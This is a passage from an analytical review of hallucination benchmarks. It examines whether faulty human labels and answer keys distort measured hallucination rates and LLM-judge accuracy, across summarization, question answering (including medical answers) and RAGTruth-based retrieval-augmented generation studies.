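| Judge's recall | 80% | 84% | 80% |
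| Judge's false-alarm rate | 9.4% | 4.9% | 5% |

The review overstates the judge's recall and, slightly, its accuracy, but it brings the other figures much closer to their true values. With reviewers this good, I'd use the revised labels rather than the originals.

Real reviewers make mistakes, though, and Alonzo and Pepe are particularly concerned about a resolver whose errors resemble those of the test under evaluation. If the judge's explanations persuaded the reviewers to accept its 40 false alarms as well, the measured prevalence would be 23% and the judge's measured accuracy would be 97%.

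### How far explanations sway reviewers

Atasoy and colleagues' reviewers could have adopted the judges' errors in this way, because they saw the judges' reasons and spans but no reason for the original label. When the judges disagreed with each other, the reviewers had an argument for each side, but when both judges opposed the label, the reviewers had two arguments for changing it and none for keeping it. Only cases where both judges opposed the label can raise the combined score.

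Suggestions from a model can change people's labels a great deal. In an experiment reported in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowd workers tagged excerpts from community conversations with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Without help, the workers' majority labels included 40% of the tags GPT-4 chose. When the workers saw GPT-4's tags, the figure was between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels made with its help. *The LLM Effect* (2024) found a similar shift among expert annotators, whose agreement with a model on the topics in a set of transcripts rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they saw its suggestions.

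Tagging themes is subjective, however, and a person may accept a reasonable tag that they would not have thought of. Fact-checking is closer to what Atasoy and colleagues' reviewers did. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowd workers to decide whether difficult claims were true. Different groups saw different material along with each claim, including explanations from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 and gave the right verdict 78% of the time:

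| Shown with the claim | Workers' accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Workers' accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |

When the explanation was wrong, workers who read it did worse than workers who had no help. Another group saw both the passages and the explanation, which is closest to the position of a reviewer who has the article and a judge's reasons. This group relied less on wrong explanations, but was no more accurate overall than the workers who saw only the passages.

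*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including wrong ones, but that inconsistencies in an explanation could reduce their reliance on wrong answers. A reviewer who reads two consistent but mistaken reasons has no such inconsistency to notice.

The reviewers' workload and attitude to AI also matter. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Those who had to correct each figure they rejected accepted more wrong ones. People who were skeptical of AI caught errors more reliably than people who favored automation, and attitude predicted performance better than any demographic factor. Atasoy and colleagues relied on only two reviewers, so adding one or two with a different attitude to AI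 might have changed the result noticeably. The two reviewers mostly agreed with each other, but that is not very reassuring because both had read the same reasons. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement can overstate the quality of labels when annotators have all seen the same suggestions.

The evidence is mixed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a fact-checking study, describes earlier findings on explanations and reliance as conflicting. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), annotators of hate speech agreed with each other about equally well with a model's hints (0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement) and without them (0.57). Hints that pulled everyone strongly towards the same answers would probably have made a bigger difference. But the annotators in the round without hints had already worked with hints, and agreement among annotators doesn't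 show how often they agree with the model.

### Votes that included the judges

A five-way vote settled the last disagreements, with one vote each for the two reviewers, the two judges and the existing label. The reviewers are on opposite sides, so their votes cancel out, and the label changes only if both judges oppose it. Any change therefore raises both judges' scores.

Medical researchers have used similar rules. *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)*, a review of chlamydia and gonorrhea studies, lists one that compared four tests and counted a patient as infected if at least two were positive. The FDA advises against comparing a new test with any standard that uses the new test's own results, because such a standard is likely to favor it. The extreme case is a label written entirely by a language model. Chen and colleagues' judge reached 93.0% against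 labels of this kind.

However, the votes can't account for most of the result. The reviewers initially disagreed on 22 cases, 5 in QAGS-C and 17 in SummEval. Even if all of these had gone to a vote and every vote had favored the judges, the reviewers themselves would still have sided with both judges in at least 10 of 21 cases in QAGS-C and 38 of 63 in SummEval. That would be no better than chance for QAGS-C, but still a majority for SummEval.

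### Persuasion or discovery?

The published counts show that the reviewers' decisions closely followed the judges' flags. At least one judge had flagged a hallucination in 101 of the 141 disputed summaries, and the final label was "hallucinated" for 94 of those 101. Both judges had passed the other 40, which the annotators considered hallucinated, and the final label was "hallucinated" for only 13 of them. Labeling a disputed summary hallucinated whenever either judge flagged it would have reproduced most of the final labels.

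We would see this result if the reviewers were too easily persuaded, but also if the judges were mostly right, because an error is much easier to confirm than to find. When a judge marks a span and gives a reason, the reviewer knows where to look. The articles average only 359 words in SummEval and 383 in QAGS-C, so a reviewer can read the whole text and see whether it supports the span. Theme tagging offers no such check, and Si and colleagues' unaided workers had nothing to check the claims against. For plain contradictions and invented details, I think it is more likely that the judges found real errors than that the reviewers were too easily persuaded.

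The argument is weaker for ambiguous summaries and harmless additions, where the article alone doesn't determine the right label and a confidently stated reason could sway the reviewer. It is also weaker when both judges pass a summary, because neither has flagged a span and the reviewer has to search the whole summary for an error. It also gets weaker as the source gets longer, because confirming that a detail appears nowhere in a long document takes far more work than checking a short news article.

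A blinded review could distinguish between the two explanations. New reviewers would see each article and summary with one span highlighted, but not the reasons, the label or who had chosen the span. Some spans would be those the judges flagged and the first reviewers accepted, and others would be decoys from sentences that the article clearly supports. If the judges had found real errors, the new reviewers should confirm most of the flagged spans and reject nearly all the decoys. If the first reviewers had merely been persuaded, the new reviewers should reject many of the flagged spans. A second group, chosen at random, would also see the judges' reasons, which would show how many more labels change when reviewers see them. Attaching deliberately wrong reasons to a few decoys would show how many of those changes are mistakes.

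## Does the underestimation appear in question answering?

In question answering, whether a benchmark overestimates or underestimates hallucination depends on how it grades the answers. Short-answer tests compare each reply with a stored correct answer, and mistakes in the stored answers make models appear to hallucinate more than they do. Long answers have no stored answer to be compared with, so annotators have to find the errors themselves. In medicine, which provides the most direct evidence, annotators missed most of the errors.

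### Wrong answers in the answer key

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with stored answers. A language model compares each reply with the stored answer and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the stored answer is wrong or out of date, the grader can mark a true reply as a hallucination even when it compares the two correctly.

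Suppose that a model attempts every question and answers a fraction a of them truthfully, and that a fraction e of the stored answers are wrong. A true reply to a question with a wrong stored answer always counts as an error. A false reply to such a question counts as correct only if it repeats the stored mistake, which happens with some probability m. If these questions are no harder than the rest, then

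measured error rate − true error rate = e[a − (1 − a)m].

The right-hand side is positive for any model that is right more than half the time, whatever m is. A weaker model could benefit from a bad answer key, but only by repeating many of the key's mistakes. With e = 3% and no repeated mistakes, a true error rate of 50% appears as 51.5%, while a true error rate of 5% appears as 7.9%. Relative to the true error rate, the distortion is therefore largest for the best models.

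An e of 3% is realistic. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) cites about that figure for SimpleQA and notes that GPT-5 with web search scored 95.1%. If GPT-5 never repeated a mistake in the answer key, its true accuracy would be about 98%, and more than half of its apparent failures would be errors in the key. But a model that searches the web may well repeat some of those mistakes, because the people who wrote the answer key also relied on web pages.

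In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found more problems among the harder questions. They removed near-duplicates and rebalanced the topics, favoring questions that three leading models had all answered incorrectly. This and other filtering left 1,218 questions. They then compared sources and dropped 145 questions (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, which combines its accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on those it attempted, then rose from 54.0 to 56.5. It reached 58.4 once the answer key accepted a range of values for numerical answers. For example, the original key gives Lilongwe's longitude as 33.7738 degrees, and the revised key accepts anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022.

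The 12% isn't a rate of wrong stored answers, because it includes ambiguous questions and leaves out answers that Haas and colleagues corrected and kept. It is probably also higher than the figure for SimpleQA as a whole. Good models all seem to fail a question whose stored answer is wrong, so selecting for difficulty tends to pick out such questions.

A small audit of TriviaQA in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) shows the same concentration. One of the researchers checked the stored answers to 50 questions, half of which a model had apparently got wrong. Three stored answers were incorrect, all among the 25 apparent errors. The researcher also checked 50 questions that at least one version of the model had answered correctly, and every stored answer was right.

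Some stored answers were once correct but are now out of date. *ECUAS$_n$* (2026) gives examples from TriviaQA, including questions about the last British man to reach a Grand Slam singles final and the father-in-law of the footballer Sergio Agüero. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) avoids this problem by using only facts that don't change or questions that state the date. Researchers can also introduce mistakes while building a benchmark. In *RealCompanion* (2026), which asks about long records of conversations, 51.3% of the questions initially had a faulty answer, wording or citation. A late rewrite had changed facts in the conversations but not in the questions, so the day might be Tuesday in a question but Wednesday in the conversation. The researchers fixed the faulty questions before release.

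Incomplete answer keys are also a problem. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) reviewed replies marked as wrong and found that some appeared to be correct answers missing from the key.

When several models agree on an answer that differs from the answer key, the key may still be right. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined about 1,000 cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models had chosen the same answer and the key gave another. An automatic verifier found the key right in 65.4% of these cases and wrong in 23.8%. In *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), experts reviewed 462 questions that automated checks had flagged and revised 78 stored answers. By contrast, when both judges disputed a label, Atasoy and colleagues' reviewers usually sided with the judges. Judges of a summary can check it against the article, whereas models that answer from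 memory can share a misconception.

Errors in an answer key also affect the score of a judge that doesn't use the key. If the key marks a true reply as false, and the judge searches the web and correctly passes the reply, the benchmark counts a missed hallucination. The benchmark then underestimates the judge's accuracy, as it did in summarization, but overestimates how common hallucinations are.

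### A "hallucination rate" that ignores correct answers

The best-known hallucination rate for short answers comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The firm takes the questions that a model did not answer correctly and calculates the share on which the model guessed instead of declining to answer. Because this figure excludes correct answers, it does not measure how common hallucinations are overall.

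Take two invented models that each face 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong answers, share of all questions | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 10 | 10 | 10% | 50% |
| Model B | 30 | 20 | 50 | 20% | 29% |

Model B gives twice as many wrong answers but has the lower rate. On Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate, at 1%. It almost always declines when it can't answer correctly, which is useful, but the rate doesn't measure how much it knows. The firm's main index takes knowledge into account by rewarding correct answers and penalizing wrong ones, with no penalty for declining.

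Errors in the answer key would also raise this rate. If they caused three of Model A's 80 correct replies to be marked wrong, the model's rate would rise from 50% to 57%. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, an LLM agent wrote the questions from academic and industry sources, so the key's accuracy depends partly on that agent.

### Errors that annotators miss in medical answers

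In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) measured what share of the errors people find when they read long answers, which can contain dozens of claims, most of them true. They collected 541 answers from Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Twenty medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers read the answers in sections, each roughly a paragraph or a list item, and marked factual errors and claims that misrepresented certainty, risk or urgency. GPT-5 then judged the sections too.

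The main analysis covers 1,741 sections that contained a claim and had at least two annotators. The annotators all gave the same verdict on 77% of these sections, but they unanimously reported an error in only six. Cecil and Freedman sent 834 sections to new reviewers. In nearly all of these, either the annotators had disagreed (402) or only the judge had found an error (389). At least one general practitioner and one fact-checker reviewed each section. The general practitioners confirmed an error in 692 sections (83%) and the fact-checkers in 596 (71%).

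The new labels changed the apparent quality of the judge completely:

| Checker | Labels treated as correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | after the doctors' review | 87% | 21% |
| One annotator | after the fact-checkers' review | 75% | 20% |
| GPT-5 judge | after the doctors' review | 90% | 71% |
| GPT-5 judge | after the fact-checkers' review | 90% | 80% |
| GPT-5 judge | annotators' unanimous labels only | 2% | 83% |

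A single annotator found about one in five errors. Without the second review, a judge that found most of the errors would have looked useless, because 98% of its flags would have counted as false alarms.

The original labels also understated how common errors were. On average, about 8% of the annotators' verdicts on a section reported an error. After the review, about 40% of sections had an error according to the doctors and 35% according to the fact-checkers. Ordinary chatbots may well make fewer errors, since a quarter of the answers came from a prompt designed to insert one.

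The judge missed errors that people caught, so it could not simply replace them. Its recall divided by its precision was 0.79 against the doctors' labels and 0.89 against the fact-checkers', so the error rate it reported was also lower than either group's. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it described errors as "fairly rare" and instructed the judge to be very confident before reporting one.

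The medical professionals missed a larger share of errors than the other annotators. Against the doctors' labels, their recall was 12%, compared with 22% for the students and 37% for the AI researchers. The students and researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on what they knew. The groups saw different sections, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that looking things up helps more than expertise does.

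Overall ratings were even less informative. Among answers of one or two sections in which every section contained an error, the most common overall rating was fully accurate. Averaging across sections can't explain this, because these answers had no error-free section to raise the average.

### How much of the gap comes from the review

The reviewing doctors gave a first verdict before they read the annotators' and the judge's comments, and they reported an error in 65% of those verdicts. After they read the comments, that share rose by 20 percentage points. The increase deserves little weight because the comments might have persuaded them, as in the summarization review, and the form asked them to assume that the comments were correct.

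Even the first verdicts weren't fully independent, because the form mentioned that earlier reviewers had noticed issues and the doctors could go back and change their answers. Still, counting only the first verdicts gives a prevalence of roughly 30%, nearly four times what the annotators reported.

The doctors also applied a broader standard than the annotators. Their instructions listed nonexistent publications among minor errors, while the annotators were told not to verify references. Some of the doctors' comments were about clarity or missing information. However, about half of the sections they confirmed had a comment about wrong medical information, such as an incorrect symptom or an invented treatment. Counting only those sections would still put prevalence at about 20%.

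The reviewers mostly skipped sections in which neither the annotators nor the judge had flagged an error, so measured recall is probably too high for both. The choice of sections also favored this judge, because the reviewers checked everything it had flagged. To see how much this mattered, Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 nine more times and Gemini 3.5 Flash nine times. Median recall was 67% to 74% for GPT-5 and 59% to 65% for Gemini, depending on which reviewers' labels they used. Median precision was between 81% and 83%, and some of the apparent false alarms may have been real errors that nobody had reviewed. Gemini found about three times as many errors as a single annotator, even though its output had not been used to choose the sections.

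Cecil and Freedman then looked for the same pattern in MedExpert, an existing benchmark of chatbot answers about maternal and mental health. Doctors reviewed 124 sections on which the GPT-5 judge disagreed with the benchmark's label. They confirmed an error in 51 of the 65 sections that only the judge had flagged (78%), and in 32 of the 59 that only MedExpert's annotators had flagged (54%). Both the annotators and the judge had therefore missed real errors. However, MedExpert set out to label errors that could harm patients, and some of the 51 may not fit that description. One concerned the classification of a cheese, though another, about how much vaginal bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, could plausibly do harm.

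### Blind relabeling in related tasks

Reviewers can't be persuaded by existing verdicts they don't see. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) used such a blind review on four datasets, none of them for question answering. In each dataset, annotators had labeled whether one text was consistent with another. A group of four language models, including GPT-4, relabeled 160 examples per dataset. Two of the researchers then judged the examples on which the models disagreed with the original label, in shuffled order and without seeing either verdict.

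| Task | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong | Share of disagreements where the label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| Fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| Paraphrasing | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

In three of the four tasks, the label was right more often than the models that disputed it. Atasoy and colleagues' reviewers, who did see the judges' reasons, sided with the judges much more often. Those judges were also newer, so the difference can't be attributed to blinding alone.

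The corrected labels raised GPT-4's accuracy from 0.73 to 0.83. The procedure favored the models used to pick out the disputed examples, but GPT-4o, which wasn't one of them, also improved, from 0.74 to 0.83. DeBERTa, a small model trained on other examples from the same datasets, fell from 0.76 to 0.73, possibly because it had learned the annotators' mistakes.

Higher accuracy for the judges did not necessarily mean that hallucinations were more prevalent. In the summarization data, only about 11% of the summaries were labeled "consistent", but the label error rate was 16.9%. Even if every "consistent" label was wrong, at least a third of the errors must have been faithful summaries that annotators had called unfaithful. The labels would have understated prevalence only if about four in five "consistent" labels were wrong, so it is much more likely that they overstated it.

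Dialogue and fact verification are the closest of these tasks to question answering. Their labels were wrong at very different rates, and the published results don't show whether annotators more often missed hallucinations or rejected supported statements. In one dialogue example, annotators rejected the statement that Hillary Clinton was the nominee in 2016, although the source said so. The study therefore supports the claim that faulty labels obscure how accurate LLM judges are, but not that annotators generally miss hallucinations.

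### Marking errors and rewriting them

Medicine is a specialized subject, and annotators might do better with general knowledge. *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vázquez, Mickus et al., 2025) presents Mu-SHROOM, a dataset of answers to factual questions in 14 languages. Annotators highlighted every part of an answer that Wikipedia didn't support. The overlap between their highlights ranged from 0.45 for one set of English answers to 0.87 for Italian, where 1 means everyone marked exactly the same characters. English, Spanish and Chinese had more annotators per answer, which automatically lowers the score, but this explains only part of their low agreement.

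Disagreement doesn't show whether annotators marked too little or too much. The dataset also can't be used to estimate how common hallucinations are, because the organizers chose answers that seemed to contain them. When they checked 100 separately sampled answers in each of nine languages, the number with factual mistakes ranged from 46 (Basque) to 97 (Arabic) of the 100.

Giving people a task that demands closer reading can show whether they overlook errors. In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to correct 150 of Mu-SHROOM's Chinese answers instead of marking the errors. Four people rewrote each answer, two with Google and two with GPT-4o, and the researchers treated the deleted text as hallucinated. An average of 269 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer were deleted by at least half of the rewriters,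 while 195 were marked by at least half of the original annotators. The gap was much wider for tokens that everyone deleted or marked, at 157 against 30.

This fits the idea that people overlook errors when they only mark them, but it isn't a clean test, because the original annotators could consult only Wikipedia and were told to mark as few characters as possible. Each answer also had up to six annotators, which makes unanimity harder to reach.

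Deleted text is also an imperfect measure of errors. In one example, an answer named *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as David Sandberg's first film and added that it won the Palme d'Or. The rewriter changed the title to *Lights Out* and deleted the sentence about the prize. *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* did win the Palme d'Or, so the rewriter deleted the sentence only because the answer was now about another film. Nobody checked how many of the additional deletions corresponded to additional errors, so the experiment can't show how much the original labels understated hallucination.

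### Checking answers against their sources

Fan and colleagues' HalluHard requires the model to cite a source for each factual claim, which makes long answers easier to check. It has 950 opening questions on law, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model generates two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers.

For all subjects except programming, the judge extracts claims with their citations. It searches the web in up to five rounds and opens the cited documents, including PDFs. It selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words in total. It then decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either check, and partial support counts as failure. For programming, the judge reads the whole answer and looks for nonexistent packages, functions and installation commands.

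Opening the source matters because models often cite a real document for something it doesn't contain. On research questions, 7.0% of the claims made by Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had a faulty reference, but 29.5% lacked support in the source.

To validate the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking ten research answers with around 120 claims. The judge agreed with them on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content checks, while the students agreed with each other on 93.5% of references and 92.5% of content checks. An older judge that reads only search snippets agreed with the students on 81.8% of content checks. The newer judge's extraction step also found three valid claims that both students had overlooked and four that only one had overlooked, so even careful readers with plenty of time miss some claims.

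In a second check, one person reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts on legal claims and agreed with 94% of them on references and 86% on content. Reviewing decisions the judge had already made may have raised the agreement.

Agreement rates don't show whether a judge reports too many hallucinations or too few. Fan and colleagues describe mistakes in both directions. The judge rejected a real court case because it couldn't confirm the page numbers, and it accepted a claim that overstated the ruling in another. Content disagreements occurred in roughly 12% of cases. If a judge with that disagreement rate measured a hallucination rate of 30%, the true rate would be about 18% if all the disagreements were false alarms and about 42% if all were misses. The real bias is probably much smaller than either extreme, but the published validation doesn't establish its direction.

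### Where the suggestion holds

Atasoy and colleagues' suggestion fits long medical answers well. Annotators of those answers missed far more errors than they wrongly marked, and the gap is too large for persuasion or a broader standard to explain easily. But the evidence comes from one team, and the main results depend on a single judge prompt. Outside medicine, the rewriting experiment supports the suggestion only weakly.

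The underestimation of how common hallucinations are does not carry over to short-answer tests. Wrong reference answers inflate the error rate of any reasonably accurate model, as both arithmetic and the audits show. The size of the effect is less certain, because most of the audits looked at questions that were already difficult or suspect. In both kinds of test, however, faulty labels can make a judge that checks the facts for itself look worse than it is.

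## Does the underestimation appear in retrieval-augmented generation?

The labels of RAGTruth, a widely used RAG benchmark, seem to understate how common hallucinations are. Two teams later relabeled some of its answers and found far more hallucinations than the original annotators. The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because one team used a language model to choose which answers to review and the other belongs to a company that sells a hallucination detector. LLM judges also tend to flag too much in RAG, so a judge's estimate of the hallucination rate can be too high even when the labels undercount hallucinations.

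### How RAGTruth got its labels

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected 17,790 answers from six language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, on three tasks for *RAGTruth*. The models summarized news articles, answered everyday questions using three retrieved passages, and described restaurants and bars using a structured record and a few customer reviews. *RAGTruth* treats all three tasks as RAG, but only the question-answering task uses documents fetched by a search step.

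Annotators with a degree in English, communications or a related subject saw the source and all six answers on one page. They marked each hallucinated span as either a conflict with the source or baseless information, and as either evident or subtle. Two people labeled every answer independently, and a third review followed if they differed considerably. The two agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination, though they could sometimes have agreed because both missed the same error.

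The final labels put a hallucination in 29% of the answers to questions, 30% of the summaries and 69% of the business descriptions.

The annotators marked anything absent from the source as a hallucination, even if it was probably true. For example, they marked a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards if that wasn't in its record. They also tagged the additions that might be true, which lets other researchers leave them out. According to the published counts, 29% of the hallucinated spans in question answering have this tag, compared with 8% in summaries and 10% in business descriptions. Labeling for factuality instead of faithfulness would therefore change the question-answering labels much more than the summarization labels.

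### Two rounds of relabeling

The smaller relabeled set, RAGTruth++, is public as Blue Guardrails' *ragtruth-plus-plus*. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two annotators independently reviewed 408 of RAGTruth's summaries and answers to questions, and that the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865.

The tenfold rise probably doesn't apply to the rest of RAGTruth. Its summaries and answers to questions average 0.43 marked spans each, so 408 typical ones would have about 176. The chosen answers had only half as many, which left more room for an increase. Span counts are also a poor guide to prevalence, because one bad answer can contain several spans, and an annotator can mark the same error as one long span or three short ones. Blue Guardrails has a commercial interest in hallucinations appearing common and hard to find, because it sells a detector, which its *Hallucination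 Detection Comparison* tests against rival products.

Yu and colleagues relabeled a larger set of 2,675 answers from RAGTruth's test set, called RAGTruth-Enhance, which covers all three tasks. A language model first compared each answer with its source and flagged 1,546 answers (58%) where its label differed from the original annotation. Two of the researchers then independently reviewed every flagged answer and discussed their disagreements. They kept the original annotations for the other 1,129 answers.

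The review found hallucinations in 676 answers that previously had none marked. Yu and colleagues report 1.68 times as many hallucinated answers after the review, and 3.1 times as many hallucinated spans. If the review relabeled few answers from hallucinated to clean, these figures imply that the share of answers labeled hallucinated rose from about 37% to about 62%.

They sorted the 3,540 added spans by type:

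| Type of error | Added spans | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization that the source doesn't support | 1,367 | 39% |
| Numerical or logical inconsistency | 900 | 25% |
| Inference stated as fact | 621 | 18% |
| Interference from the model's prior knowledge | 286 | 8% |
| Other | 366 | 10% |

One numerical error involved an illness that, according to the source, affected 100 people, 95 of them passengers and five crew. The model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". An annotator could easily miss this because both numbers appear in the source.

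### How much comes from question answering?

RAGTruth-Enhance includes summaries, so part of the increase could repeat what Atasoy and colleagues found. Yu and colleagues don't break the added labels down by task, but the original labels limit how many of the changes could be in the business descriptions. Each of the three tasks has about 890 test responses. Roughly two-thirds of the business descriptions already had a marked hallucination, so only about 300 could change from clean to hallucinated. More than half of the 676 changes must therefore be in the summaries and the answers to questions.

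We don't know how the changes divide between those two tasks, and RAGTruth++ also mixes them. The relabeling therefore shows that annotators miss hallucinations when a model writes from a source, but not whether they miss more or fewer in RAG than in summarization.

### Can the new labels be trusted?

As in the summarization review, Yu and colleagues examined almost only the disputed answers. They also checked a random sample of 70 undisputed answers and found more than 98% correct, which means at most one error. With a sample this small, the true error rate could be as high as about 8%. That would be 87 of the 1,129 undisputed answers, or about 3% of the whole set, so errors among them can't change the overall result much.

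The 676 changed answers matter more. Yu and colleagues give 1,546 as both the number of flagged answers and the number whose annotations changed. Taken literally, this means the reviewers changed the annotations of every flagged answer, whereas Atasoy and colleagues' reviewers kept 41 of the 141 labels they examined. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since Yu and colleagues' count of changes includes answers that already had one span and gained another. Still, if the reviewers never upheld the original annotation, there is some reason to suspect that they deferred to the model. They also knew that every answer they saw was in dispute, and they were developing a detector that they would test on the new labels.

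Some of the added spans depend on a very strict reading. In one, the source says that Turkey is the easiest place to enter Syria from, and the model calls it a "common route" into the country. A lenient reader would probably accept that. Generalizations and inferences of this kind make up 56% of the added spans.

However, RAGTruth's original rules were already this strict and counted inferred details as subtle hallucinations. In one of Niu and colleagues' examples, a recipe says to stir in onions, the model writes "cooked onions", and the annotation marks it as baseless. Annotators who followed that rule consistently would have marked many of the generalizations and inferences that Yu and colleagues added. These could therefore be real omissions by RAGTruth's own standard, even if many would not matter to a user.

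Even without the added generalizations and inferences, the number of spans would nearly double. If half of the 676 answers whose labels changed actually had no hallucinations, prevalence would still be about 50%, compared with 37% under the original labels. The increase therefore looks reliable, but its exact size, a factor of 1.68, does not.

The original labels may also have understated the accuracy of LLM judges, but this is less certain because Yu and colleagues don't score any detector against both sets of labels. On the original labels, Niu and colleagues' GPT-4 Turbo judge had a precision of only 33% on questions and 32% on summaries. On RAGTruth++, a single prompt to the smaller GPT-4o mini had a precision of 86%. Incomplete original labels could explain this gap, but the judges and prompts also differed, and precision rises when more of the answers are hallucinated, even if the judge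 is no better at detecting them.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Yu and colleagues built the new labels to test RT4CHART, a detector that uses a language model to check each claim in an answer separately. In their example, a user asks about the rules for a free trial. According to the retrieved text, the trial lasts 14 days, only new users who verify their identity qualify, and they may request one seven-day extension.

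The detector first splits each sentence of the answer into claims, without looking at the source. It then compares each claim with overlapping passages from the source and decides whether each passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. At this stage, it marks a claim as contradicted if any passage contradicts it, and as supported if at least one passage supports it and none contradicts it.

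Finally, the detector checks every claim again against the whole source, because the evidence for a claim may be spread across several sentences. No single passage supports the claim that verified new users can get a seven-day extension, but the full text does. The claim that the trial includes priority email support remains unsupported. If any claim fails this final check, the detector counts the whole answer as hallucinated.

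The table compares RT4CHART, run with two language models, to HHEM, a trained classifier from Vectara. The last column is recall divided by precision.

| Detector | Labels | Precision | Recall | Flagged / labeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini | RAGTruth++ | 85% | 72% | 0.85 |
| RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini | RAGTruth-Enhance | 78% | 92% | 1.18 |
| RT4CHART with GLM-4.7 | RAGTruth++ | 81% | 98% | 1.22 |
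| RT4CHART with GLM-4.7 | RAGTruth-Enhance | 66% | 99% | 1.50 |
| HHEM | RAGTruth++ | 100% | 27% | 0.27 |
| HHEM | RAGTruth-Enhance | 89% | 61% | 0.68 |

With GPT-4o mini, the same procedure underestimates the number of hallucinations on one set and overestimates it on the other. With GLM-4.7, a stronger and more expensive model, it overestimates the number on both. The direction of an LLM judge's error therefore varies even within RAG.

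HHEM flags too few hallucinations on both sets, and incomplete labels may be one reason. Tamber and colleagues state that its open version was trained partly on RAGTruth's training labels. If those labels miss as many hallucinations as the test labels seem to, the classifier learned to pass answers it should have flagged. A public summarization leaderboard uses the same open version to measure the hallucination rates of more than 130 models. Gaps in a benchmark's labels could therefore lower published hallucination rates as well as the measured accuracy of judges.

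### False alarms or missed labels?

Chen and colleagues tested a plain LLM judge that flags about 1.8 times as many answers as are labeled hallucinated on RAGTruth's questions, and 1.4 times as many on their own benchmark, TRIVIA+. Other evidence gives some idea of whether the extra flags are false alarms or hallucinations missing from the labels.

On RAGTruth's questions, hallucinations that the annotators missed could explain most of the gap between their count and the judge's. The published scores imply that the annotators found a hallucination in about 18 of every 100 test answers and that the judge flagged 32. Yu and colleagues' review raised the number of hallucinated answers by a factor of 1.68 across all three tasks. If it did the same for the questions alone, the true number would be about 31 in 100, close to the judge's 32. Without a breakdown by task, though, this explanation is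 only plausible.

TRIVIA+ has more careful labels, so false alarms are a likelier explanation there. It contains 3,224 answers from three models to questions from five existing datasets that include source texts. Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators and had them label each sentence of an answer as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. In the first part of the work, two annotators labeled each sentence, and up to four more joined if they disagreed. Chen and colleagues then removed the weakest annotators and collected three votes on each remaining answer.

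The task was still difficult. At the end of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. When three people voted independently, their agreement was only 0.46, where 1 is perfect. The remaining labeling errors could raise or lower the measured prevalence of hallucinations, since annotators can miss the one error in a hallucinated answer or mark one supported sentence "not mentioned" in a faithful answer. The judge appears to raise false alarms on about 19 of every 100 answers, but some of these may be hallucinations that the annotators missed.

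The 35% prevalence in TRIVIA+ isn't an estimate for ordinary RAG either, because Chen and colleagues saved annotators' time by choosing questions on which the largest model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. Such answers are more likely to be wrong. Prevalence also differs greatly by source, from 14% on questions about COVID-19 to 50% on DROP, which requires reasoning over a paragraph. If the judge's error rates were the same on every source, it would flag about 37% of answers to the COVID-19 questions, more than twice the labeled rate, and about 56% on DROP, close to the labeled 50%.

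Labels from a language model can't settle the question. The LLM judge's labels matched the human ones on just 75% of answers. When they replaced the human labels, the F1 of the judge whose prompt included a few labeled examples rose from 0.69 to 0.93. The F1 of a smaller model, which Chen and colleagues had trained on human labels, rose only from 0.66 to 0.71.

### Evidence that judges flag too much

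*LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of false alarms. The researchers needed hallucination labels for three models that RAGTruth doesn't cover, so they ran those models on RAGTruth's tasks and had Qwen2.5-32B, an older open-weight model, mark the unsupported spans. They then checked 90 answers by hand, 30 from each task.

| Task | Answers with a flagged span | Flagged spans |
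|---|---|---|
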